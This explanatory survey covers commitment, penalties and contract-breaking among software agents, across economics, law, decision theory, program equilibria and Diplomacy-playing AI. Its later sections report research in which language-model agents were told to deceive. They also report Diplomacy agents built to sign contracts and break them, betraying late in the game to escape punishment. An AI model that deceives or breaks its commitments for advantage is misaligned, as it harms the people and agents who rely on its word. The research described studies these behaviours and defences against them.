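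The algorithms require the probability of each outside offer, which designers of real markets often don't know. Andersson and Sandholm therefore ran simulations in which agents made long sequences of contracts. They varied how agents met, how agents set prices, whether agents looked ahead, and whether agents pursued their own payoff or the total. According to *Leveled commitment contracts with myopic and strategic agents* (2000), the best penalties in every setting were low but greater than zero, and contracts with such penalties did better than both binding contracts and contracts with no penalty. When penalties were low, agents that did not look ahead reached a higher total payoff, and reached it sooner, if they pursued their own payoff than if they tried to maximise the total.

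Short-sighted agents can also get stuck in a loop, repeatedly leaving a contract and signing an equivalent one. Penalties that rise over time prevent this, but only if time is measured on one clock for the whole market. According to Sandholm and Lesser, *Leveled commitment contracting among myopic individually rational agents* (Andersson and Sandholm, 1998) found that starting a new clock for each contract was not enough, because signing again would reset the penalty.

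The parties can also bargain over the penalty themselves. In the model in *Negotiation Over Decommitment Penalty* (An and Lesser, 2011), two agents take turns proposing a price and a penalty together. Each agent seeks the contract that is best for itself, which may not be the one with the highest total payoff. Even so, in simulated markets with many agents, negotiated penalties produced a higher total payoff than penalties set from outside.

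### Several negotiations at once

A buyer that bargains with many sellers at once can use a cancellable deal as insurance. It accepts a decent offer early, keeps looking, and pays to cancel if it finds a better offer. Nguyen and Jennings built such a buyer in *Reasoning about commitments in multiple concurrent negotiations*. In an earlier version, deals bound only the sellers.

The fee in the new version is a percentage of the deal's value to the buyer, and it grows as the deadline approaches. Suppose the buyer accepts a deal worth 0.58 in round 6 of 10, with a fee that rises from 5% to 10% by the deadline. The fee for leaving in round 9 is 8.75% of 0.58, or about 0.05.

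Nguyen and Jennings ran each setting 1,000 times, with up to 30 sellers. "Loyal" sellers never left a deal, "loose" ones always left for a better offer, and "partial" ones left half the time.

| Sellers | Negotiations ending in a deal: 5% fee | 100% fee | Value to the buyer: 5% fee | 100% fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Loose** | 97% | 84% | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| **Partial** | 98% | 92% | 0.62 | 0.43 |
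| **Loyal** | – | – | 0.63 | 0.40 |

Higher fees made deals less likely to survive because the sellers' rules for leaving do not include the fee, so raising it mainly discouraged the buyer from leaving. The buyer stayed in early, mediocre deals, and if the seller then left, the buyer had little time to find another. The results might be quite different if the sellers also weighed the fee.

A patient buyer, which accepted only offers that compared well with what it expected from other sellers, got better deals than a greedy buyer, which accepted any improvement. The patient buyer also completed at least as many deals. But the paper concludes that buyers that want more agreements should be greedier, which contradicts its results.

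### Deposits for coin flips

Outside offers and coin tosses call for different penalties for breaking a contract. An outside offer may mean that the parties can do better apart, so a good penalty is low enough that agents sometimes pay it. A coin toss only settles who bears the cost of a deal that is still worth making, so the penalty should be high enough that nobody ever breaks the contract.

If the loser can only stop work, a penalty above 2 is enough in the multi-plan deal and one above 3 in the mixed deal.

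A penalty that is slightly too low doesn't stop a robot from leaving. Suppose the loser of the multi-plan deal can leave by paying the winner 1.9. It leaves, and the winner does the job alone and gets 2 + 1.9. Each robot then averages 1, the same as with no penalty, instead of the 3 it would average if both kept the deal. If the penalty goes to an outsider, the average is 0.05.

Both robots must hand over the deposit before the toss, since neither knows who will lose and the loser would have no reason to pay afterwards. The deposit must also be larger if breaches may go unpunished. If the winner can prove only half of all refusals, the multi-plan deal needs a deposit above 4.

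If robots can post deposits, one could pay the other 5 in advance for help with its goal instead of tossing a coin, and each would get 3 for certain. But the paid robot would still need a deposit to give it a reason to do its 2 units of work. Tossing a coin also suits robots with little to spend, because a robot that keeps the contract gets back its deposit of slightly more than 2, whereas a robot that pays 5 does not get it back.

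### Who collects the penalty

If the winner of the toss collects the loser's deposit, a very large deposit gives the winner a reason to obstruct the loser or accuse it falsely. In the multi-plan deal, a refusal by the loser cuts the winner's payoff from 8 to 2, a loss of 6. A deposit of 7 would bring the winner's total to 9, more than it would get if the loser cooperated. The deposit should therefore be between 2 and 6. In the mixed deal the range is narrower, from 3 to 4, because the lucky agent loses 4 if the other stops and both get nothing.

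The semi-cooperative deal has no such range. If the loser takes the last block for good before the winner can move it, the loser gains 10 and the winner loses 10. Any penalty high enough to deter the loser also makes the winner slightly better off when the loser breaks the deal.

If a forfeited deposit goes to somebody other than the winner of the dispute, the winner no longer gains from a finding that the other side broke the deal, but the recipient may. An escrow agent, a third party that holds deposits until both sides have performed, should therefore not keep forfeited deposits if it also decides who broke the deal. Paying the agent a flat fee would be safer, though the parties must still trust it not to steal both deposits.

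A program can replace the escrow agent. The computer scientist Nick Szabo proposed "smart contracts" in the 1990s and cited the vending machine as a simple ancestor. Today, the term usually means a program on a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers maintain together. The program can hold digital money and pay it out under rules that neither party can change alone.

This works very well when everything the parties have promised is on the blockchain. If Ann and Bill were swapping digital tokens instead of parcels, a program could carry out both transfers or neither. Neither person could end up with both tokens, so the prisoner's dilemma would disappear.

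But a blockchain program can't lift a block or see whether a robot has lifted one. It depends on an oracle, which is a person, sensor or service that reports outside facts to it, and the oracle may be mistaken or bribed. The parties could avoid using an oracle if the program released the deposits only when both agreed that the job was done. A robot that has done no work could then refuse to agree until the other offers it a share of the money.

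If the robots settle the toss by naming odd or even, as Ann and Bill could, each can submit a sealed answer and then open it. The robot that opens second already knows the result and may refuse to open if it has lost. The program should therefore treat failure to open as a loss and keep the deposit until the loser has also done its work.

A program that enforces a contract also enforces any mistakes in its code. In 2016, an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by a program on the Ethereum blockchain, and diverted about 3.6 million ether. Most of the people running Ethereum agreed to alter the blockchain's record and return the money. The code was therefore binding only as long as the people running the network did not override it.

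### Damages and efficient breach

A court can consider facts that a program has no access to, and can make a party pay even if that party posted no deposit. The usual remedy for breach in English and American law is expectation damages, a sum meant to leave the injured party as well off as performance would have. The loser of the multi-plan toss would owe the winner 6 for refusing to do work that costs 2, so it would do the work. In the mixed deal, the unlucky agent would owe 4 if it broke the deal to avoid a loss of 3, so it would also comply. The buyer's penalty of 6 in the earlier example followed the same principle, since it covered exactly what the seller could expect to lose.

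Some lawyers and economists conclude that a party should break a contract whenever it can pay full damages and still be better off than if it had kept the contract. They call this efficient breach. Suppose a seller has promised a machine for 100 to a buyer who values it at 120, and someone else offers 150. The seller can take the 150, pay the first buyer 20, and keep 130. The first buyer is no worse off, and the machine goes to the person who values it most.

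The legal scholar Daniel Friedmann attacked this reasoning in 1989. If the seller had to deliver, the first buyer could resell the machine for 150, and the second buyer would still end up with it. Requiring delivery would only change who gets the extra 30, which Friedmann thought belonged to the person who had been promised the machine. Seana Shiffrin, a philosopher, objected in 2007 that the law was failing to support the moral duty to keep promises. Steven Shavell, an economist of law, had already replied to moral objections of this kind in 2006. He argued that contracts seldom mention every event, and that the parties would often have agreed to payment in place of performance if they had discussed it.

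A leveled-commitment contract avoids much of this quarrel, because the parties have discussed leaving and the contract allows it for an agreed sum. The case for efficient breach is weaker when a court has to estimate the loss afterwards. Losses may be hard to prove and lawsuits are expensive, so a party may leave even when it gains less than the other side loses.

Damages also affect what the parties do before anyone leaves the contract. A buyer sure of full compensation may spend too much in reliance on a delivery that might never come. Ponka's thesis (2009), *Commitment Models and Concurrent Bilateral Negotiation Strategies in Dynamic Service Markets*, studied this problem from law and economics in simulated markets for online services. It examined how the rules for leaving a contract affect how much the parties rely on it, whom they deal with, whether they sign and whether they perform.

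Since a Supreme Court decision in 2015, English courts have refused to enforce a sum payable on breach if it is out of all proportion to the injured party's legitimate interest in performance. A court should readily enforce a deposit of 3 against a loss of 6, but might not enforce one of 100. The rule does not normally apply to a fee for using a right to cancel, so whether it covers a leveled-commitment contract can depend on how the contract is worded.

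Coin-flip deals face a further obstacle because some legal systems will not enforce bets. Under the German civil code, gaming and betting create no obligation. English law was similar until the Gambling Act 2005. A court might well decide that a coin toss to divide up useful work is not a bet, but designers could not count on this everywhere.

### When software makes the contract

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered a contract made entirely by programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an automated program. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine cut off its supply of market prices. B2C2's program fell back on a preset price of about 10 bitcoin for one ether, roughly 250 times the market rate, and the exchange's software sold other customers' bitcoin at that price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day.

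Under Quoine's terms, completed trades were irreversible. Quoine argued that the trades were void because the customers on the other side had made a mistake and B2C2 knew it. Programs have no beliefs, so the majority asked what B2C2's programmer had known or believed from the writing of the program up to the time of the trades. They found no knowledge of such a mistake, and the court held by four to one that Quoine had broken its contract. The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

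The majority's approach suited a program that did exactly what its code specified. It is harder to apply to a language model, whose developers may not know what terms it will accept in a particular negotiation.

UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. Under it, a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed what an automated system did. The system's actions generally count as those of the person who uses it, even if the result was unexpected. The exception is when that person could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew or should have known this. A model law has force only in countries that enact it.

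In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, allows "electronic agents" to form contracts even if no human knows the terms. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its website chatbot told a passenger, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal made the airline compensate the passenger, whom the chatbot had misinformed about a refund, for negligent misrepresentation rather than breach of contract.

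In 2026, the law still generally treats an AI agent as a tool and the person or company using it as the party to the contract. The outcome is less clear when an agent exceeds its instructions or another program tricks it into a bad deal. It then depends largely on what the user had authorised and what the other side could reasonably believe.

For small deals between strangers, even settled law may be of little use. Nobody would go to court over 2 units of work, and the winner of a toss may not be able to find out who was using the agent that lost. In such cases, the agents have to rely on a deposit paid before the toss, rather than a court, to enforce the deal.

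## Whether a rational agent pays after losing the flip

Agents that cannot post deposits, sue or expect to meet again could still keep a coin-flip deal if the loser simply paid. Philosophers and decision theorists disagree about whether a rational agent would pay. Vladimir Nesov described the purest test case, which involves no contract, in *Counterfactual Mugging*, a 2009 post on the web forum LessWrong.

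A predictor that is always honest and always right about what people would do tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks Ann for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays her $10,000, but only if she would have paid the $100 on tails. Ann learns all this after the coin has landed tails.

Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth 1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. Now that Ann has lost, paying costs her $100 and brings her no benefit, since she will never see the predictor again. With advance notice, she could have done what Schelling's house buyer did and agreed to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if she refused to pay.

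One reader of the post suggested an everyday version. Only two $100 lottery tickets are left, and one wins $10,000. Ann is out, so her neighbour buys one for her, and it loses. Some readers thought she should repay him. Others replied that she has a friendship to protect, and that the neighbour might have given her the prize whether or not she would have repaid him for a losing ticket. Nesov's version rules out both possibilities.

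### Arguments for paying

Thomas Hobbes discussed a similar question in *Leviathan* (1651). His opponent, the Foole, thinks it reasonable to break a covenant whenever he would benefit, even if the other side has already performed. Hobbes answered that nobody can survive without allies, and that people will accept a known cheat as an ally only by mistake. The cheat can't count on such mistakes, so breaking the covenant is unreasonable even if it turns out well. This argument requires that other people find out what the Foole is like and that he still needs them. It gives Ann no reason to pay, because she has no later dealings to protect.

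In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier asked which disposition it is rational to have. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever benefits it most at the time. A constrained maximiser keeps agreements that benefit it, as long as it expects the other side to keep them too. Gauthier argued that constrained maximisers do better because others are willing to deal with them, and that it is therefore rational to act as they do.

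His argument requires people to be able to judge each other's dispositions better than by guessing. In the parcel swap, let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Two of them recognise each other and swap with probability *p*. With probability *q*, a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for its own kind and loses its parcel. The average payoffs are then

- 1 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* for a constrained maximiser
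- 1 + 2*rq* for a straightforward maximiser.

The constrained maximiser does better if *p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*. If half the population is constrained, recognition has to be more than three times as likely as being fooled, and if only a tenth is, more than eleven times as likely. If nobody can tell the two types apart, *p* equals *q* and the straightforward maximiser always does better.

Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A "sophisticated" agent foresees which plans it would later abandon and never adopts them, so it either refuses a coin-flip deal or pays for an enforcer. A resolute agent adopts the best plan and, though still free to stop, carries it out because it adopted that plan. It therefore gets the benefit of the deal without paying for an enforcer. In a deal between two agents, each needs some evidence that the other is resolute, which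 isn't necessary when a plan involves only one person, such as a plan to save money. Resolute choice also assumes that the agent made a plan, which Ann never did.

An agent that follows updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009, pays in Ann's situation. It works out which policy, or rule for what to do after each possible observation, had the highest average payoff before it observed anything, and then follows it. The best policy here includes paying on tails. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, agents that follow either of the two older theories, causal and evidential decision theory, refuse. Causal decision theory counts only what an act causes, and Ann's payment cannot cause the coin to land heads. Evidential decision theory counts what an act is evidence for, and Ann already knows that the coin landed tails, so paying is no evidence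 of heads.

The updateless argument also needs someone who can predict the agent's policy, though not very accurately. If the predictor is right with probability *a* whichever policy Ann has, paying is the better policy when 5,000*a* − 50 > 5,000(1 − *a*), that is, when *a* is above 50.5%.

What the predictor rewards matters more. Another reader imagined a second predictor, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused the first one. If Ann had more than about a 33% chance of meeting the second predictor instead of the first, refusing would be the better policy. Defenders of paying replied that once the first predictor has appeared, Ann has far more reason to believe in it than in the second. A critic objected that this reply relies on updating, which is not allowed under the theory. Under the theory, whether Ann should pay does depend on the probabilities she starts with, and it is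 unclear what those should be.

### Arguments for refusing

Those who would refuse can agree that Ann should have wanted to be a person who pays, but they deny that this gives her a reason to pay now. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the standard example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him thoroughly irrational for a while, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does under its influence is still irrational.

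Parfit also imagined being stranded in a desert at night. A passing driver would take him home for a reward, payable on arrival, but Parfit can't lie convincingly and knows he would have no reason to pay once home. The driver can see this and leaves him there. An agent that always does what is best at the time can therefore do worse than one that keeps its word. Parfit accepted that it may be rational to become someone who keeps promises, but he did not think this made it rational to keep each promise.

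In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983), a billionaire offers $1 million to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a day of illness and no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks the intention, and the billionaire pays before it is time to drink. By then there is no reason to drink. Kavka concluded that someone who knows this in advance can't form the intention, however much they want the money.

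The driver and the scanner both have to read the agent, as the predictor does. But the cases differ in what the agent has already received:

| | Already received when the time comes | Better off than with no deal, after performing? |
|---|---|---|
| **Parfit's desert** | A ride home | Yes |
| **Kavka's toxin** | $1 million | Yes |
| **Loser of a multi-plan deal** | Nothing | No |
| **Counterfactual mugging** | Nothing | No |

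In the 1990s, Gauthier came to hold that an agent should carry out a plan only if it can still expect to do better that way than if it had never adopted the plan. The stranded driver and the toxin drinker pass this test. The loser of a coin toss fails it, so Gauthier's view gives the loser no reason to pay, even though he is a leading defender of keeping agreements.

Some people find it more natural to pay if the situation is common. According to LessWrong's current entry on the problem, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that most people would say yes if the predictor regularly asked such questions. But an agent that expects to be asked again may have an ordinary reason to pay, just as the robots had one when they met every morning.

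In another variant, neither side of the coin is unlucky. Whichever way it lands, the predictor asks for $100, then pays $10,000 to anyone who pays and would also have paid on the other side. Agents that would pay either way are certain to gain $9,900, and those that refuse get nothing. This seems to favour paying, but an agent's decision here is also evidence of whether it would have paid on the other side, and so of whether it will get the $10,000, whereas in Nesov's case an agent that pays after losing the flip can't receive any money.

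### Programs that read each other

People can't easily prove what they are disposed to do, but a software designer can publish the program. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied games in which each player submits a program, the programs can read each other, and each then chooses an action for its owner. In the parcel swap, Ann and Bill could both submit this one:

*If the other program is identical to this one, post the parcel. Otherwise, keep it.*

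Both programs post their parcels, and Ann and Bill get 2 each. If Ann submits any other program, Bill's program keeps his parcel and she gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which each player chooses a program.

The same rule would sustain the robots' multi-plan deal. Two copies of a program that helps whichever robot wins the flip would get 3 each on average. If one designer submits a program that never helps, the other robot won't help that designer's robot either. The unhelpful robot's average then falls to 1, or to 2 if it can pursue its own goal unopposed after losing.

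Tennenholtz proved more generally that, in any game, program equilibria can produce any average payoffs the players could reach by randomising independently, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it. If a player submits a different program from the agreed one, the other programs hold that player to this minimum.

### Repairing the copy rule

The copy rule is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding an irrelevant comment to one of the two programs makes the other defect. Two designers with the same intentions would also get 1 each if they wrote their programs in different languages.

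One fix is to replace the comparison with a proof. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. No program can exploit FairBot as long as FairBot's logic proves only true statements.

Two FairBots will cooperate with each other, although this is less obvious because each must first find a proof about the other. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a formal system that can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true" can also prove *P* itself. Let *P* be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If *P* were provable, each would find a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate and *P* would be true. The system can prove this implication, so it can prove *P*. Both programs find the proof and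 cooperate.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it would get more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring, before it cooperates, a proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, used the proof checker Lean to verify that programs still cooperate when they search only for proofs up to a fixed length, provided the limit is high enough. They also determined what happens when such a program meets its opposite, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, so they must make opposite moves. The first program can't be exploited, so it defects and its opponent cooperates.

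Proofs may be impossible to find if the other program is a large neural network. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) suggested running the other program instead. His program cooperates with a small probability, and otherwise simulates what the other program would do against it and copies that move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates without simulating, and the others copy it. If the small probability is 5%, this takes 19 simulations on average. Both programs therefore always cooperate, while a program that always defected against his would get an average of 1.1 in the parcel swap. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that the two programs need not use the same probability.

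With three players, each program has two others to simulate, and the number of simulations can grow without end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solved this by having programs use random numbers to decide in advance how many levels of simulation to run. If the programs all see the same random numbers, they can reach nearly every outcome that a binding contract could. Without shared random numbers, simulation can't reach every outcome that the copy rule can.

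### The commitment folk theorem

Tennenholtz's theorem doesn't cover coin-flip deals, because his players randomise separately. Suppose two players can each fight or give way. If both fight, they get 2 each. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If neither fights, both get 0. Each player does better by fighting, whatever the other does, so neither a public coin nor private advice helps. In Tennenholtz's program equilibria, the most they can both get on average is 3.125, when each fights with probability 5/8. Tossing a coin to decide who fights alone would give them 5 each on average, but the loser would rather fight and get 2 than give way and get 0.

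*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) shows how to make such a deal hold. Each player chooses a commitment device, which picks the player's action based on the other player's device. The device could be a program, a lawyer with instructions or a published promise to match a competitor's price. The paper proves that, for any two-player game with finitely many actions, there is a set of devices that lets the players reach in equilibrium any average payoffs a binding lottery could give them, as long as each gets at least its security level. The devices are voluntary, so either player can play the original game without one.

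In the proof, each player submits a number between 0 and 1, a proposed lottery and a fallback action. If the two lotteries match, the devices add the numbers, drop any whole part and use what remains to draw the outcome. For example, 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3, which might mean that the first player fights and the second gives way. As with naming odd or even, neither player can bias the draw if the other picks a number at random. If the lotteries don't match, both devices use the fallback action, which in this game is to fight. A player who proposes a different lottery therefore gets at most 2, so both players do better by proposing the coin toss, which gives each of them 5 on average.

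A device must respond to the other device, not to the action it produces. Otherwise, two shops could each promise to charge $50 less than the other, and no pair of prices would satisfy both promises. The players also have to agree on one lottery out of a great many, and Kalai and colleagues suggest they do this through ordinary conversation. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the approach to players with private information, whose devices can reveal it under certain conditions.

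### Keeping a deal and changing the game

These results do not show that Ann should hand over her $100. In a program game, each player makes a single choice before the draw, and that choice affects what the other program does. A player who submits the copy program is acting in its own interest. Someone who thinks Ann should refuse on tails could consistently submit that program, and would gladly have bound her to pay before the toss. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's assumption that designers build robots to keep their commitments changes the game in the same way. McClennen and the defenders of updateless decision theory make the stronger claim that an agent should perform even when it is still free to walk away and would gain by doing so.

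A published program changes the game only if it is the program that runs. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if each player can always substitute a program that looks the same to the other side but acts differently, the pure equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the original game. In the parcel swap, both players therefore keep their parcels. Testing a program doesn't solve the problem if it can behave differently outside the tests. For a coin-flip deal, the designers must also be unable to replace their programs after the flip, since the loser's designer would want to.

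Partial information about another program can still help programs cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations that chose among eight programs for the prisoner's dilemma, with more successful programs becoming more common. When programs could read each other fully, every simulated population ended up cooperating completely, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. When programs had only partial information about which program they faced, cooperation generally increased with the amount of information.

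### Language models with readable strategies

Language models can now write and interpret such programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would always cooperate with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when the researchers scrambled all the names in the code.

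In the main experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played ten rounds of a game against each other. The agents then read each other's code and wrote new programs, for ten versions in all. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive when it helped. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, and the cooperative ones lost only a moderate amount to the others.

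The programs relied on reading each other's code mostly in the first version. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler and settled on variants of tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other side's last move, so their cooperation came more from repeated play than from readable commitments. Cooperation also depended on the game. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to simulate which type of agent would spread, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over in the prisoner's dilemma. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the plain payoff maximisers always took over.

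*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) studies a game closer to a one-off coin-flip deal. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and either shares them equally or takes them all. The other player can do nothing about it. Each player's strategy is a short text in plain English, and a language model reads both texts and applies the dictator's. Glass ran nine strategies against each other in both roles and measured benefit so that a player gained about five times as much from receiving a share as they lost by giving one.

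| Strategy | Total score |
|---|---|
| **Share only with those who would share with this strategy** | 59.1 |
| **Always share** | 48.1 |
| **Always take** | 40.4 |

Two other models made the same decision as the first in at least 96% of cases. The ranking depends on which nine strategies took part and partly on the model that applied them. When two strategies would each share only if the other would, both sharing and taking are consistent with the texts, and the model chose sharing.

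Glass takes the results as support for functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless decision theory, over causal decision theory, but the experiment can't distinguish the two. A dictator who considered only the consequences of the decision at hand would always take. But a causal reasoner choosing which text to submit would also pick a conditional one, because the text affects how other dictators treat its author. To distinguish the theories, the experiment would have to let the players reconsider after learning which of them was the dictator.

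## Programs that bargain over moves in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game from the 1950s in which seven players fight over a map of Europe. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player wins by holding 18 of them. Each turn, the players first talk, usually in private, and may agree on anything they like. Then each player secretly writes orders for its armies and fleets, and all the orders take effect at once. The rules don't bind players to their agreements, and players can't read each other's strategies, so they have only talk and the prospect of later dealings to rely on.

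The players need agreements because a lone unit can't dislodge another. Suppose Ann wants a province that a third player's army occupies. Her unit will fail if it attacks alone, but may succeed if Bill orders a neighbouring unit to support it. Bill can promise his support and then send his unit into a supply centre that Ann has left unguarded. As in the parcel swap, neither sees the other's move until it is too late to respond. But they will face each other again next turn, when the board has changed.

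### Bargaining as if promises were binding

Some Diplomacy programs treat agreements as binding. D-Brane, which Dave de Jonge and Carles Sierra described in 2017, has one part that negotiates and another that chooses orders. If the negotiator agrees that two players will both keep out of a province, the other part considers only orders that respect the deal. In 2017 and 2018, an international competition invited researchers to write new negotiators for D-Brane. None did significantly better than D-Brane with no negotiator. De Jonge and his colleagues found evidence that coordination is essential to the game, which suggests that binding agreements helped little because the negotiators couldn't find good ones.

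In 2020, de Jonge and Dongmo Zhang studied what players can gain from binding agreements in games played move by move. They let the players bargain over their future moves and commit to them, whereas game theorists usually solve such games backwards, assuming that each player will do what is best for itself at every later move. A position's negotiation value is what each player can expect from bargaining, given what would happen if they failed to agree.

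In a parcel swap where Ann moves first, for example, Ann and Bill still get 1 each in equilibrium. The negotiation value is 2 each, because they would both commit to posting. De Jonge and Zhang also wrote a program that estimates these values by simulating many possible continuations of a game. It did much better than programs that could not negotiate and came close to the theoretical values.

### Two ways to make a contract

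Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game*, designed negotiators for binding contracts, then tested them in games where contracts could be broken. They started with programs trained to play Diplomacy without talking, first by imitating human games and then by trial and error. These programs could estimate each player's chance of winning from any position. A program chose its orders by sampling many possibilities, simulating what the other players might do, and picking the orders that gave it the best average chance of winning.

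Kramár and colleagues added two negotiation protocols. Under both, a contract covered only the coming turn.

In the first, players could agree only to peace, a contract under which neither player could attack the other's units or enter its supply centres. The contract took effect if both players proposed it. An agent proposed peace if it had a better chance of winning in its simulations with the contract than without it.

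In the second, a contract fixed every order that both players would give. Each agent could propose one contract to each other player, and then chose one of the contracts it had proposed or received. Two agents had a deal only if they chose the same contract, so an agent that asked for too much was likely to lose its partner to another player. The agents looked for contracts with a large product of the two sides' gains, much as Zlotkin and Rosenschein's robots did. They measured these gains against what each side could get without the deal, including by dealing with another player.

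When two agents would each accept either of two contracts but preferred different ones, this second protocol chose between them by coin flip. The agent that lost the flip still expected to do better under the chosen contract than with no deal, but it might do better still by signing the contract and then breaking it.

Kramár and colleagues first made contracts binding and played 10,000 games for each mix of negotiators and silent players. Negotiators who could agree to peace contracts won up to 56% more often than silent players, and those who could agree to contracts on exact orders won up to 2.49 times as often. The negotiators' advantage grew with their number, because each had more possible partners.

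### Signing contracts and breaking them

Kramár and colleagues then added agents that negotiated in the same way but did not have to keep their contracts. A "simple deviator" chose its orders as if it had signed nothing. A "conditional deviator" assumed that its partner would keep the contract, compared its best orders under the contract with the best orders that would break it, and broke the contract whenever doing so improved its chances even slightly.

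Both types of deviator beat the original negotiators, and conditional deviators won two or three times as often as the negotiators did. The original negotiators were vulnerable because they gave only orders that their contracts allowed and chose those orders on the assumption that their partners would do the same. Exact-order contracts also revealed precisely where the negotiators' units would go. Because the negotiators ignored earlier breaches, they would sign with the same deviator again on the next turn.

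An agent built for binding deals is therefore easy to exploit when deals are not binding. Getting better at finding deals does not protect it, because agents that break deals find and sign the same ones.

### Breaking off relations and hitting back

Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. In one, if a player broke a contract with an agent, the agent stopped dealing with that player for the rest of the game. This greatly reduced the deviators' advantage and in some cases reversed it.

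The other type, which they called a sanctioning agent, also tried to make the offender lose. After a breach, it no longer chose the orders that gave it the best chance of winning. It chose those that maximised its own chance minus the offender's. Suppose a sanctioning agent can choose between two sets of orders:

| | Punisher's chance of winning | Offender's chance | Everyone else's combined chance |
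|---|---|---|---|
| **Ignore the breach** | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| **Hit back** | 13% | 25% | 62% |

The sanctioning agent retaliates because 13 − 25 is higher than 15 − 30. When most agents were sanctioning agents, deviators won much less often than the sanctioning agents did. Neither defence puts an agent at a disadvantage when everyone keeps their contracts, because the agents then behave exactly like the original negotiators.

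However, punishing a player who breaks a contract can also hurt the punisher. In the example, the punisher loses 2 percentage points and the offender loses 5, and all 7 go to players who did nothing, so each player would rather leave the punishing to someone else. Kramár and colleagues avoided this problem by building agents that always punish breaches of their own contracts.

### Betrayal near the end

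The deviators had been easy to punish because they broke contracts for tiny gains, often early in the game. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed a deviator that could learn when to break its first contract. It kept every contract until the immediate gain from a breach was above one threshold and the danger of retaliation was below another. The danger counted as low if none of its partners was strong, or if one partner had nearly all of the other players' remaining chance of winning, since that partner would probably try to stop the deviator anyway.

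They tested many pairs of thresholds, each in more than 40,000 games against six sanctioning agents. The best pairs gave these results:

| | Peace contracts | Exact orders |
|---|---|---|
| **Extra wins, compared with a sanctioning agent** | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| **Contracts kept** | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| **Average turn of the breach** | 82 | 93 |
| **Average length of games with a breach** | 101 turns | 110 turns |
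| **Share of games with a breach that the deviator won** | 53.1% | 52.6% |

The advantage is very small. If every game had a single winner, the deviator would win about 14.5% of games under peace contracts and each sanctioning agent about 14.3%. The deviator waited for a good opportunity, so it may already have been well placed to win before the betrayal, and the figures in the last row do not mean that betrayal raises the chance of winning to more than half.

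Punishment prevented most breaches because a program that broke an agreement early gained an advantage for one turn but made an enemy for the rest of the game. Near the end, little time is left to punish a breach. The robots that met every morning had the same problem if they knew which round would be their last. Diplomacy has no fixed last turn, but players can often see from the board that the end is near. People also sometimes keep their promises until one crucial betrayal late in the game.

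Kramár and colleagues did not think a group of sanctioning agents would stay honest if its members could keep learning. Each could gain slightly by copying the late betrayal, or by no longer punishing others when doing so hurt the punisher. As more agents broke their contracts, punishing them would do more harm to those who punished. The researchers therefore called the arrangement only a near-equilibrium. In a simple repeated game, by contrast, the threat of punishment can make cooperation fully stable. They suggested having the same agents play many games together, or adding reputations or something like a court.

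The deviator could adjust only two thresholds, so a more flexible deviator might have gained more. The agents had also learned to choose moves in games without communication, and the researchers did not retrain them once they could negotiate.

### Cicero's changes of plan

In November 2022, Meta announced Cicero, a program that negotiated with people in ordinary English. It scored more than twice the human average across 40 games in an online league. A planning system chose its moves, and a language model wrote messages to fit the plan. Its makers said they had trained it to be "largely honest and helpful", and one of them said it would "never intentionally backstab" its allies.

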